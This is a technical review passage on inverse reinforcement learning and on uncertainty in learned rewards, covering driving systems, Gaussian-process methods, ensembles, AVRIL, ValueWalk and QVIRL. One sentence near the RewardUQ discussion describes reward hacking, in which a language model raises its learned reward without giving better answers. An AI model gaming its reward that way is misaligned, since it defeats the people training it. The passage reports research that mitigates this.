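A self-driving car can avoid the large planning problem by considering only a small set of candidate trajectories. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system from the self-driving company Motional that takes this approach. DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories, discards those that fail a simple safety check, and scores the rest with a neural network of about 88,700 parameters. The probability of the expert's trajectory has the usual MaxEnt form, but $Z$ is now a sum over at most about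 150 candidates, so there are no Bellman equations to solve. This made it practical to work with 182,032 recorded scenes from Las Vegas, about 556 hours of driving, three fifths of which were used for training.

The list of candidate trajectories may not contain what a good driver would do. Phan-Minh and colleagues checked this by finding the candidate closest to each human trajectory. On a distance score that also penalises differences in heading, the closest candidate averaged 0.31 and the network's choice averaged 1.22, so most of the error came from choosing among the candidates. However, they had removed scenes with lane changes, so the list mainly had to cover different ways of accelerating and braking along one lane.

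The car then drove on the Las Vegas Strip with a safety operator on board. Without the safety check, it drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the check, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules of the test required it, such as in construction zones. The drives show that a deep reward learned with IRL can control a car in dense traffic, but fewer than 20 miles are far too few to estimate how safely it does so.

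Some newer driving research uses the term IRL more loosely. *IRL-VLA* (2025) trains a neural reward model to reproduce driving-simulator scores that measure, for example, whether the car caused a collision or obeyed traffic lights. People designed those scores, so the model does not infer an expert's goals from demonstrations.

The method in *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to DriveIRL, although the paper does not call it IRL. A neural network scores candidate trajectories, and part of its training uses the same MaxEnt probability, with the candidate closest to the recorded trajectory as the target. The data contain about 4 million usable frames from 11,162 occasions when people took over from the driving software of production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai.

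People often take over too late, and MaxEnt IRL handles such consistent mistakes badly. Ren and colleagues therefore add candidates in which the human correction begins earlier, in steps of half a second. They also train the network to lower the score of what happened in the six seconds before each takeover, relative to the alternatives. They use the highest-scoring candidates as improved training examples for the driving software, so the scoring network never has to run in the car. In simulations reconstructed from real scenes, the success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, compared with 75.3% when the software only imitated the recordings.

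## What uncertainty did Gaussian-process rewards provide, and what did neural networks drop?

A reward inferred from demonstrations can be uncertain because there are too few of them, or because several rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. More demonstrations reduce the first kind of uncertainty but may not reduce the second. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) gives both as reasons to infer a posterior over rewards instead of a single estimate. The main GP methods for IRL computed very little of this posterior, even though a GP is a distribution over functions, so neural networks gave up less than that definition suggests.

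### What ten demonstrations leave open

Take the walker who leaves by exit A eight times and by exit B twice. In the MaxEnt model, the probability $p$ of leaving by A depends only on the difference $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, and the likelihood is

$$P(D \mid \Delta) = p^8 (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

It peaks at $\Delta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Under a flat prior, the posterior over $\Delta$ has the same shape as the likelihood. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there, which for $n$ demonstrations gives a standard deviation of

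$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}} \approx 0.79$$

The exact posterior is somewhat skewed and has a standard deviation of 0.88. Under the approximation, the range within two standard deviations of the peak corresponds to values of $p$ from 0.45 to 0.95, so ten demonstrations don't quite establish that the walker prefers A. With 100 demonstrations at the same split, the standard deviation falls to 0.25 and the range narrows to 0.71–0.87.

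Adding 5 to both rewards changes their sum, $r_A + r_B$, but leaves every probability unchanged, so a flat prior on the sum stays flat however often the walker leaves. The demonstrations show which exit is better and by how much, but not whether either is better than staying inside for a reward of 0. That matters a lot if the walker can stay, but not if the next choice is again between A and B.

Whole grids have the same ambiguity. If all paths are equally long, adding a constant to every cell's reward raises every path's total reward by the same amount. Assuming that the expert is strictly optimal allows even more rewards. Qiao and Beling note that even a reward of zero everywhere fits such an expert, because every policy is optimal under that reward. MaxEnt excludes a zero reward here because the walker favours one exit, but it can't determine the added constant.

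A proper prior keeps the sum finite without adding evidence about it. Suppose the two rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as under a GP whose kernel treats the exits as unrelated. The Laplace approximation then gives these standard deviations:

| Demonstrations | Difference $r_A - r_B$ | Sum $r_A + r_B$ | Reward of A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
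| 10 | 0.65 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The uncertainty about A's reward hardly falls after the first ten demonstrations, and what remains comes almost entirely from the prior. A map that shows only one error bar per state therefore mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. It must also include the covariances to show that the rewards of A and B are each uncertain but their difference is nearly certain. Bajgar and colleagues call such covariances crucial for the same reason, though for $Q$ values rather than rewards.

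If the walker has never had the chance to use exit C, the standard deviation for exit C stays at 1, even after a million departures through A and B. This uncertainty comes from scarce data, but only demonstrations that include C can reduce it.

### Error bars that grow with distance

A GP gives the variance of the reward at a new feature vector $x_*$ in closed form:

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - K_{*u} K_{uu}^{-1} K_{u*}$$

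$K_{*u}$ contains the kernel values between $x_*$ and the inducing points. The first term is the prior variance. The second is the amount by which the stored rewards reduce that variance, and it vanishes when $x_*$ is unlike all the inducing points.

Take the two inducing points from the earlier kernel example. One lies a step from both a fire and a bucket and has a reward of +1, and the other lies a step from a fire and three steps from a bucket and has a reward of -1. If the walker moves away from the fire while staying one step from a bucket, the GP predicts:

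| Distance to fire | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Four steps from the fire, the Gaussian process's prediction has almost returned to the prior. The standard deviation of 1 means that the cell's reward is unknown rather than known to be neutral.

But the zero in the first row is too optimistic for IRL. The formula treats the stored rewards as exact, when the fit has in fact inferred them from a few noisy actions. If $S$ is the posterior covariance of the stored rewards, the full variance has a third term:

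$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - K_{*u} K_{uu}^{-1} K_{u*} + K_{*u} K_{uu}^{-1} S K_{uu}^{-1} K_{u*}$$

If the two exits are the inducing points, the short formula gives exit A a standard deviation of 0 after ten demonstrations, while the full formula gives 0.78. The short formula is especially misleading for GPIRL, which adds random states to its inducing points, because it would assign zero variance to cells that no expert has visited.

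### Avoiding uncertain states, or asking about them

A planner can use the variance to avoid states whose reward is uncertain, for example by subtracting one standard deviation from each mean. The cell two steps from the fire then scores $0.61 - 0.80 = -0.19$, and a familiar cell with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.2. The familiar cell now ranks higher, even though its mean is lower.

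The clearest early demonstrations of such caution used linear rewards. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a robot learns from a single demonstration on a grid with white and red cells. The maximum-likelihood reward makes red only slightly worse than white. But the posterior gives some probability to rewards that make red much worse, so a policy that limits the loss in the worst 1% of cases avoids the red cells. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies the idea to robots crossing different kinds of terrain. Terrain that appears rarely in the demonstrations has a more uncertain reward weight, so the robot avoids it. Neither method uses a GP, so the caution comes from the posterior, not a kernel.

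The other use of uncertainty is to choose which states to ask the expert about. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) measures how uncertain the model is about the expert's action in each state, and uses this to choose where to request the next demonstration. On randomly generated MDPs, every version of this strategy led to significantly faster learning than choosing states at random. Measuring uncertainty about actions also avoids the problem of the unknown constant, because actions depend only on differences in value.

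### What GPIRL and Deep GP IRL did with their variance

Levine and colleagues suggested both uses as future work at the end of their 2011 paper. One was a "conservative" policy that avoids regions of high reward variance, and the other was a training procedure that identifies states where the expert should give more demonstrations. GPIRL sets the variance to zero and predicts with the mean, so it returns a point estimate, as the network does.

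Deep GP IRL accounts for some uncertainty in its latent features during training, but Jin and colleagues set the variance of the rewards to zero, as in GPIRL. They also give the full integral for predicting rewards in a new environment, but use point estimates instead because the integral takes too much computation. Even the full integral would leave out some uncertainty, since their approximate posterior puts all its weight on one value of each stored reward. They credit the method with "principled uncertainty handling", but their experiments measure only how good the resulting policy is and how often it breaks the speed limit.

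Qiao and Beling's predictive variance for unseen states adds a noise term to the short formula:

$$k(x_*, x_*) - K_{*s}\,(K_{ss} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} K_{s*}$$

The subscript $s$ stands for the observed states. For fixed kernel settings, this variance depends on where the expert was observed but not on how many actions were recorded there or how consistent they were. Ten actions split 8 to 2 would give the same error bar as 100 split 80 to 20. The experiments use only the mean.

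Unlike the network, the GP methods kept the complexity penalty from the marginal likelihood. Qiao and Beling's version is closer to a true marginal likelihood because it approximates the integral over rewards with a Gaussian around their most probable values, while GPIRL uses only those values.

The other is a variance that anyone can compute after training. The short formula takes almost no computation. The full formula needs $S$, which one can approximate from the second derivatives of the objective at its peak. One could estimate those derivatives by changing each stored reward slightly and recomputing the gradient. With 200 inducing points, this would take about 200 extra rounds of planning, which is a modest amount of computation on a grid the size of Objectworld but a large amount in Milton Keynes.

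### What the network kept

Weight decay is the only prior in Deep MaxEnt IRL, and Wulfmeier and colleagues report no variance for the reward. In 2015 they proposed dropout and ensembles only as future remedies for overfitting to distractors. Other researchers later used both to estimate a network's uncertainty.

Still, weight decay is a Gaussian prior, so the network has a posterior too. In the two-exit network with an extra hidden unit, the demonstrations don't determine that unit's weight $c$, so $c$ keeps its prior standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, or 1.41 at $\lambda = 0.5$. With the other weights fixed at their fitted values, lowering $c$ by one standard deviation reduces the predicted use of the third exit from 5% to about 1%, and raising $c$ by the same amount increases it to about 17%.

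One could also apply the Laplace approximation to the network. The small 2015 network has 25 weights, so its matrix of second derivatives would be smaller than GPIRL's, but the resulting variance would be harder to interpret. A GP's variance returns to a known value far from the inducing points, and its kernel defines "far". A network's variance away from the data depends on which hidden units are active there. If a ReLU unit is off at an unfamiliar input, small changes to its weights don't affect the reward, so the approximation can give low uncertainty where there is no data.

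When IRL switched to neural networks, it lost a convenient way to get error bars on the reward, though the GPIRL and Deep GP IRL experiments had not used them. Researchers later developed Bayesian neural methods to provide error bars for networks.

### Ratings give a GP something to measure

The variance of a GP reward proved useful mainly in work where people judge a robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating the task themselves. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues had a person give numerical ratings to some of a robot's attempts. A GP predicted the rating $R$ from features of the result, such as the forces at the fingertips. Because the ratings are noisy measurements of the GP's output, the posterior is exact for given kernel settings, and the variance formula needs only a noise term.

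Ratings also remove the ambiguity about the sum. If the rating scale matches the reward scale and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single rating of exit A cuts the uncertainty about its reward from 1 to 0.45. Demonstrations at the two exits cannot bring it below 0.71, however many there are.

The robot alternates between practising and deciding whether to ask. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm picks the result most likely to improve on the best one rated so far. It requests a rating only if

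$$\frac{\sigma(o)}{\sqrt{\beta}} > \lambda$$

where $\sigma(o)$ is the GP's standard deviation for result $o$, $\beta$ is here the variance of the rating noise, and $\lambda$ is a threshold. In simulations of a five-jointed arm, raising $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions with a moderate loss in performance. Setting it ten times too high made the arm fail to learn the task.

The main test used a five-fingered hand that had to lift a 350 g box without tilting it. The robot learned a successful grasp in each of three 150-grasp trials. It requested 6 ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, in which a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps. The robot could no longer repeat its best grasps, and the others it tried produced fingertip forces unlike any that had been rated. The GP's variance was high for these forces, so requests for ratings rose sharply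 and the robot learned a new grasp. A network that returned only a point estimate would have scored the new grasps without indicating that they were unfamiliar.

The robot then used the ratings from the first trial to learn to grasp a pestle, without asking for more ratings. The results are encouraging, but the researchers gave the ratings themselves, and the robot experiment did not include a version that asked for ratings at random.

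Daniel and colleagues also compared ratings with demonstrations. In a simulated task where a movement had to pass through two points, linear MaxEnt IRL with five demonstrations scored 994 out of about 1,000, and active reward learning with five ratings scored 971. With 20 instead of five, they scored 996 and 999. A rating usually takes less effort than a demonstration, so comparing equal numbers of each favours demonstrations.

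A rating is useful if it changes the robot's policy, which high variance alone does not guarantee. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, therefore estimate how much a rating would change the policy. They assume a rating one standard deviation from the prediction, update the reward model and the policy, and compare the result with the policy without that rating. On the simulated arm, this method achieved about the same reward with fewer ratings than the older rule, which kept refining the reward after the policy had stopped changing. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise finds that questions that reduce uncertainty evenly may not be the most useful for the policy.

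Spoken dialogue systems can ask users for feedback less often in the same way. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) uses a GP to predict whether a conversation succeeded. The system asks the user for feedback only when the prediction is uncertain, and otherwise uses the prediction as the reward.

### Comparing two trajectories

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) fits a GP to such comparisons. It estimates the covariance of the rewards with the Laplace approximation, so its error bars reflect the answers people gave.

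Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they again leave an additive constant unknown. Bıyık and colleagues fix the constant by setting the reward of one arbitrary trajectory to zero and adjusting the kernel to match. The variance is then zero at that trajectory and small near it, even if no trajectories there have been compared. This variance measures uncertainty about how much a trajectory's reward differs from the reference trajectory's, not about its absolute level.

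Their algorithm asks the question with the highest expected information gain. A good question has an answer that the model can't predict but the person can give with confidence. The variance that matters is that of the difference between the two rewards:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

After 100 departures from the two exits, A and B each have a variance of 0.51 but a covariance of 0.49, so the variance of their difference is only 0.06. The difference between A and the unused exit C has a variance of 1.51. With a noise level of $\sigma = 1$ in the answers, comparing A and B yields about 0.01 bits of information, while comparing A and C yields about 0.22. The covariance lets the algorithm avoid asking about uncertainty that A and B share, which comparing them cannot reduce.

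Ten people tested the method by teaching a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores, which the robot did not know. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot, and each method learned from 15 comparisons:

| Reward model and questions | Correct predictions on test questions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GP, chosen for information | 74% | 6.9 |
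| GP, random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen for information | 62% | 3.4 |

The first two rows use the same kind of reward, so the difference between them comes from using the GP's uncertainty to choose questions. The linear model did badly because its reward can only be highest at extreme speeds and angles, never at a target in the middle. Each person answered five test questions, so the gap in accuracy equals six answers out of 50. Bıyık and colleagues report that both this gap and the difference in ratings are statistically significant.

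### Did anyone check the error bars?

Error bars are calibrated if, for example, 90% intervals contain the true reward about 90% of the time. Objectworld and Binaryworld would make this easy to check, because the true reward is known in every cell. Yet Levine and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Qiao and Beling judge their methods by the behaviour the learned reward produces, and Daniel and colleagues count questions and successful grasps. Bıyık and colleagues come closest to testing calibration, since they report the log-likelihood of held-out answers in simulation, which penalises confident mistakes. But a good log-likelihood can come from accurate predictions as well as from calibrated error bars. No published test seems to measure how often the GP reward intervals from these methods contain the true reward.

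Such a test would have to allow for the unknown constant. If the prior alone determines the overall level of the rewards, checking intervals for individual rewards partly tests whether the prior was a good guess. Checking intervals for differences between rewards, or for action probabilities, would be a better test.

GP error bars might not always be reliable. On Binaryworld, a GP with $c = 0.5$, given the rewards of all nine neighbours of a good pattern, predicts -0.83 for that pattern. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5, so the true reward of +1 is 3.7 standard deviations away. With the rewards of all 511 other patterns, the standard deviation falls to 0.27 and the prediction falls to -18.9. More data shrinks the error bars even as the prediction gets worse, because the formula assumes that the kernel is right. At $c = 0.05$, the nine neighbours give a prediction of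 -0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which puts the true reward well within the plausible range. These error bars are reasonable only because the GP treats almost every unseen pattern as unknown.

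## Have neural reward models regained calibrated uncertainty and learning from few demonstrations?

Neural reward models have regained calibrated uncertainty on small grids. Bajgar and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the 90% intervals of their neural method, Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), contained the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL also learned well from few demonstrations on larger problems, but nobody has checked its reward intervals there. Earlier attempts were simpler, the simplest being to train more than one network.

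### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same demonstrations, each from different random starting weights. Their predictions should agree where the demonstrations determine the reward. Elsewhere the predictions depend on the starting weights, so their spread serves as an estimate of uncertainty.

Whether the spread is useful depends on the regularisation. The network for the walker with two exits had an extra hidden unit that affects only a third, unused exit, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about that unit's weight $c$. Without weight decay, each network keeps its random starting value of $c$, and the ensemble disagrees about the third exit. Even a little weight decay shrinks $c$ to zero in every network, so they all predict that the walker would use the third exit about 5% of the time. The spread then vanishes where there are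 no data. Pulling each weight towards its own starting value, instead of towards zero, avoids this. If the starting values come from the prior, $c$ keeps its prior spread.

In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) trained 16 networks with Deep MaxEnt IRL on about an hour of off-road driving. They observed that separately trained networks can learn meaningfully different rewards. Each training step updates one randomly chosen network, so the step needs one round of planning instead of 16.

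On the vehicle, each of the 16 networks produces a cost for every cell, and the planner can average only the highest of each cell's costs, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). If twelve networks give a cell a cost of 1 and four give it a cost of 5, the mean is 2, but the average of the highest quarter is 5. Changing the fraction of costs averaged changed how the vehicle drove on slopes and in tall grass.

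Compared with a map based on obstacle heights, the learned costs gave paths 44% closer to the human driver's and needed 57% fewer interventions. An ensemble of linear rewards achieved most of the gain in path accuracy without a neural network. Its average distance from the human path was 1.85, compared with 3.22 for the obstacle map and 1.79 for the best networks. That comparison used the mean of each ensemble, so it doesn't test whether the spread was informative.

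*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) keeps dropout on after training, so that each pass through a single network leaves out different units, and treats the spread of the predictions as uncertainty. This takes little compute, but the spread depends on the dropout rate. In the two-exit network, which has a single hidden unit, a rate of 0.1 removes the difference between the exits in a tenth of the passes. The fitted difference of 1.39 then has a standard deviation of 0.42 whether the walker has left ten times or a thousand, while the standard deviation of the actual posterior falls from about 0.79 to 0.08 over the same range. A larger network can divide the prediction among many units, but someone still has to choose a rate that suits the amount of data.

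*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tests both approaches on rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories. In its experiments, different random seeds were enough to produce a diverse ensemble.

The broadest comparison, *RewardUQ* (2026), concerns language models, whose reward models learn from people's choices between two answers, not from demonstrations. It covers two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a last-layer Laplace approximation. No method was best everywhere, and the size and starting point of the language model mattered most. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it was already tuned for reward modelling. For two representative models, the calibration error was below 0.1 for predicted preferences and below 0.01 for their upper and lower bounds, though the second measure can't detect bounds that are too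 wide. The study doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) does examine the effect on language models. It builds the reward from a few non-negative factors with a variational posterior, and this substantially reduced over-optimisation, in which a language model raises its learned reward without giving better answers.

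### From values back to rewards

Ensembles and dropout still train each network with the usual planning loop. Sampling from a posterior over rewards is harder, because the sampler may try thousands of rewards and has to plan for each one before it can compute the likelihood. Several Bayesian methods avoid this by starting from the action values. The ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal agent is

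$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Given the rewards, the unknown values appear on both sides, so one has to sweep over the states repeatedly until the numbers settle. Given the values, only the reward is unknown:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

If an action has a value of 5 and the best action in the next cell has a value of 4, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the reward is $5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1.4$. Recovering rewards this way takes about as much computation as one of the roughly 44 sweeps needed for planning on Objectworld.

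No planning is necessary because this equation gives the only reward for which a given table of action values is optimal. A method can therefore propose any action values, use them to compute the likelihood of the demonstrations, and apply the prior to the rewards the equation gives. The prior still matters because action values that predict the expert well may give implausible rewards.

### AVRIL and its single set of values

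Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this shortcut in AVRIL, short for approximate variational reward imitation learning. One network, the encoder, outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the reward. A second network outputs the action values. For each recorded transition, training maximises

$$\log P(a \mid s) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big) \;+\; \lambda \log \mathcal{N}\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a');\, \mu, \sigma^2\big)$$

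- $\log P(a \mid s)$ is the log-probability of the expert's action under a softmax over the values.
- The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's reward distribution is from the prior.
- The last term is large when the reward implied by the values is probable under the encoder. The constant $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Both networks learn together from recorded data, without planning or a simulator. This suits medicine, where nobody can try out half-trained policies on patients. Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to intensive-care records of daily decisions about ventilation and antibiotics. It matched the doctors' decisions more accurately than five other methods that learn from recorded data. The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. Chan and van der Schaar left out earlier Bayesian methods because training a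 network thousands of times would have been impractical, and they said the drawback of GP rewards was having to invert large matrices.

AVRIL's variance is less convincing than its predictions. The second network gives one value per action and therefore implies one reward per transition. How wide the encoder's distribution around that reward should be depends largely on $\lambda$. If the implied reward is 0, for example, the objective is highest at $\mu = 0$ and

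$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \lambda$$

The standard deviation is then 0.71 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0 at $\lambda = 1$. Recording the same transition a hundred times multiplies the KL and consistency terms by the same factor, so the variance doesn't change. In Chan and van der Schaar's gridworld, the standard deviation was highest in states the expert seldom visited. AVRIL can therefore distinguish familiar from unfamiliar states, but the size of its error bars has no clear meaning.

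### ValueWalk samples the values too

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) kept the shortcut but treated the values as uncertain. Its method, ValueWalk, runs a Markov chain over sets of action values. At each step it computes the rewards those values imply, scores the rewards under the prior and the values on the demonstrations, then accepts or rejects the step. The calculation is differentiable, so the sampler can use the gradient to make long moves to values that are still probable.

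On grids with known dynamics, the table gives the seconds needed for each effectively independent sample. PolicyWalk is Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler:

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

ValueWalk is about four times as fast as PolicyWalk with 9 states and 320 times as fast with 144 states. The two methods produced matching posteriors on the smallest grid.

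That grid also shows why a separate error bar for each state is not enough. The expert always heads for a final cell with a reward of 10. The posterior allows a mildly negative reward for that cell, because the expert might be going there to escape something worse. The samples show that this is plausible only if the other cells have negative rewards too. AVRIL's distributions were roughly a quarter as wide as ValueWalk's and gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and of a dangerous cell.

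ValueWalk handles continuous states by sampling the weights of a network that computes action values. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, it needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to come close to the expert's performance. After one spacecraft demonstration, AVRIL gave the expert's actions on new trajectories an average log-probability of about -10, far below what uniform guessing among the four possible actions would give. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

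Asking an expert for more demonstrations requires uncertainty estimates that respond to new data. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that AVRIL's estimates were too unreliable for this purpose. Its experiments used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead, and ran the sampler from scratch after every new demonstration.

### A Gaussian process over action values

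QVIRL replaces ValueWalk's samples with a distribution that a network can learn. It combines a neural network with a GP, but the GP describes action values instead of rewards:

1. An encoder network takes a state and an action. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal action value, along with an embedding, a short list of numbers (four in most of the experiments).
2. A GP kernel compares the embeddings of two state-action pairs and gives the correlation between their values. Multiplying by the two standard deviations gives the covariance.
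3. The Bellman equation converts this joint distribution over values into one over rewards.
4. The loss adds the negative log-probability of the expert's actions to the KL divergence between the reward distribution and its prior.

The kernel in step 2 matters because neighbouring values rise and fall together. Suppose an action's value and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 2, and the next state is certain. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and with a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the reward is

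$$4 - 2(0.9)(0.95 \times 4) + 0.81 \times 4 = 0.40$$

so its standard deviation is 0.63. Treating the two values as independent would give 2.69. The demonstrations can therefore leave the values quite uncertain while determining the reward fairly precisely.

Step 3 needs an approximation because the largest of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL uses Clark's 1961 method, which takes the maximum of two values at a time and replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler version uses only the action with the highest mean. In this example, it would set the next state's value to 0 and overestimate the reward by about 0.5.

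Uncertainty about the values also makes the predicted actions less certain. An action worth 2 more than its only alternative has a probability of 0.88 if the values are known exactly. If that difference has a standard deviation of 2, QVIRL's formula gives a probability of 0.79. A network that fits a single set of values can become very confident after one demonstration, whereas QVIRL can remain uncertain until it has more evidence.

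QVIRL avoids GPIRL's scaling problem because it predicts with the network, and the matrices in its loss grow with the training batch size rather than the number of visited states. But unlike an ordinary GP's, QVIRL's variance doesn't automatically grow in unfamiliar states. The encoder outputs the variance directly, so it has to be trained to output high variance there. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding transitions that the expert didn't produce, such as those from trial runs of the learned policy, and comparing the implied rewards with the prior on those transitions too.

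The prior can also be a GP. On the continuous driving and landing tasks, it had one length scale per feature, and these serve the same purpose as GPIRL's relevance weights. The GP prior restores the assumption that similar states have similar rewards, while a neural network represents what the method has learned.

### How good are the intervals?

The main test of calibration used 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells. For each grid, the methods received five demonstrations of five steps, which cover at most 25 of the 64 cells. ValueWalk supplied 5,000 samples from the posterior as a reference:

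| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log-density of the true reward (higher is better) | -2.43 | -2.44 | -7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True return (0 = random, 100 = optimal) | 75.4 | 70.8 | -22.2 |

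AVRIL did poorly even though Bajgar and colleagues tuned its $\lambda$ on ten other grids to match ValueWalk as closely as possible. On a smaller grid, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank nearly all its error bars to almost zero, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

The 90.1% coverage is weak evidence that QVIRL learned from the demonstrations, because the true rewards came from the same normal distribution that the methods used as their prior, with a mean of -1 and a standard deviation of 3. Intervals that ignored the demonstrations would also contain about 90% of the true rewards. If the log-density score is an average per cell, the prior alone would score about -2.52, so even ValueWalk gained less than 0.1 from the five demonstrations. The coverage does show that QVIRL avoids AVRIL's overconfidence, but QVIRL's high return is better evidence that it learned something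 useful from them.

QVIRL was also given the rationality setting that had generated the demonstrations, which determines how random the expert is. For a human expert, this setting isn't known. In a separate test with wrong settings, it was safer to assume that the expert was slightly less rational than it really was, especially with little data. But that test measured the probability of the best action, so it doesn't show how a wrong model of the expert affects the reward intervals.

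An example shows the conservative behaviour that Levine and colleagues proposed in 2011. A short cut to the goal crosses one cell with an unknown reward. If the planner uses the mean reward, the short cut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the agent takes the short cut. If the planner subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the short cut's value falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

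On the 100 random grids, caution worked less well. Bajgar and colleagues trained policies to do well in the worst 10% of cases under each method's posterior, then scored them under ValueWalk's. QVIRL's cautious policy raised the score in those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the average return under the posterior from 106.4 to 89.6. ValueWalk's gained 2.2 points in the worst cases and lost only 4.4 on average. QVIRL's approximation seems to be less accurate for extreme rewards, which a cautious planner depends on, than for typical ones. This may be partly because it uses Gaussians, while many of the true reward posteriors on a smaller grid were skewed.

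### Few demonstrations, larger problems

Bajgar and colleagues next tested QVIRL on the spacecraft task and on a simulated highway where the agent should drive fast without hitting other vehicles. They compared it with AVRIL, plain imitation of the expert's actions, and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns one set of action values. They also tested an ensemble of IQ-Learn networks to check whether training several networks would be enough.

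QVIRL reached roughly the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. After one demonstration it already gave high probability to the expert's actions on unseen trajectories, whereas the other methods overfitted at first. They caught up after about 15 demonstrations on the spacecraft task and 3 on the highway task. QVIRL's advantage is therefore confined to very small data sets, much like GPIRL's lead over the network on Objectworld.

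The last test used two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations each and only the screen image as input:

| | Pong: return | Pong: log-likelihood | Space Invaders: return | Space Invaders: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | -12.43 | 740 | -8.99 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | -2.09 | 701 | -5.19 |
| AVRIL | -5.2 | -8.79 | 658 | -18.62 |

The differences in return between QVIRL and IQ-Learn are within the margins of error, so QVIRL added a reward posterior with little or no loss in game performance. It also predicted the expert's actions on held-out games much better, though its predictions may still be poor. If the log-likelihoods are averages per action, guessing uniformly among the six standard actions in each game would score -1.79, which is better than any of these methods scored.

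The Atari prior also took a good deal of manual design. Its kernel combines measures of similarity between screen patches, their movements and overall layouts, with weights set separately for each game. A network can learn features from pixels, but somebody still had to decide which screens should have similar rewards in the absence of demonstrations.

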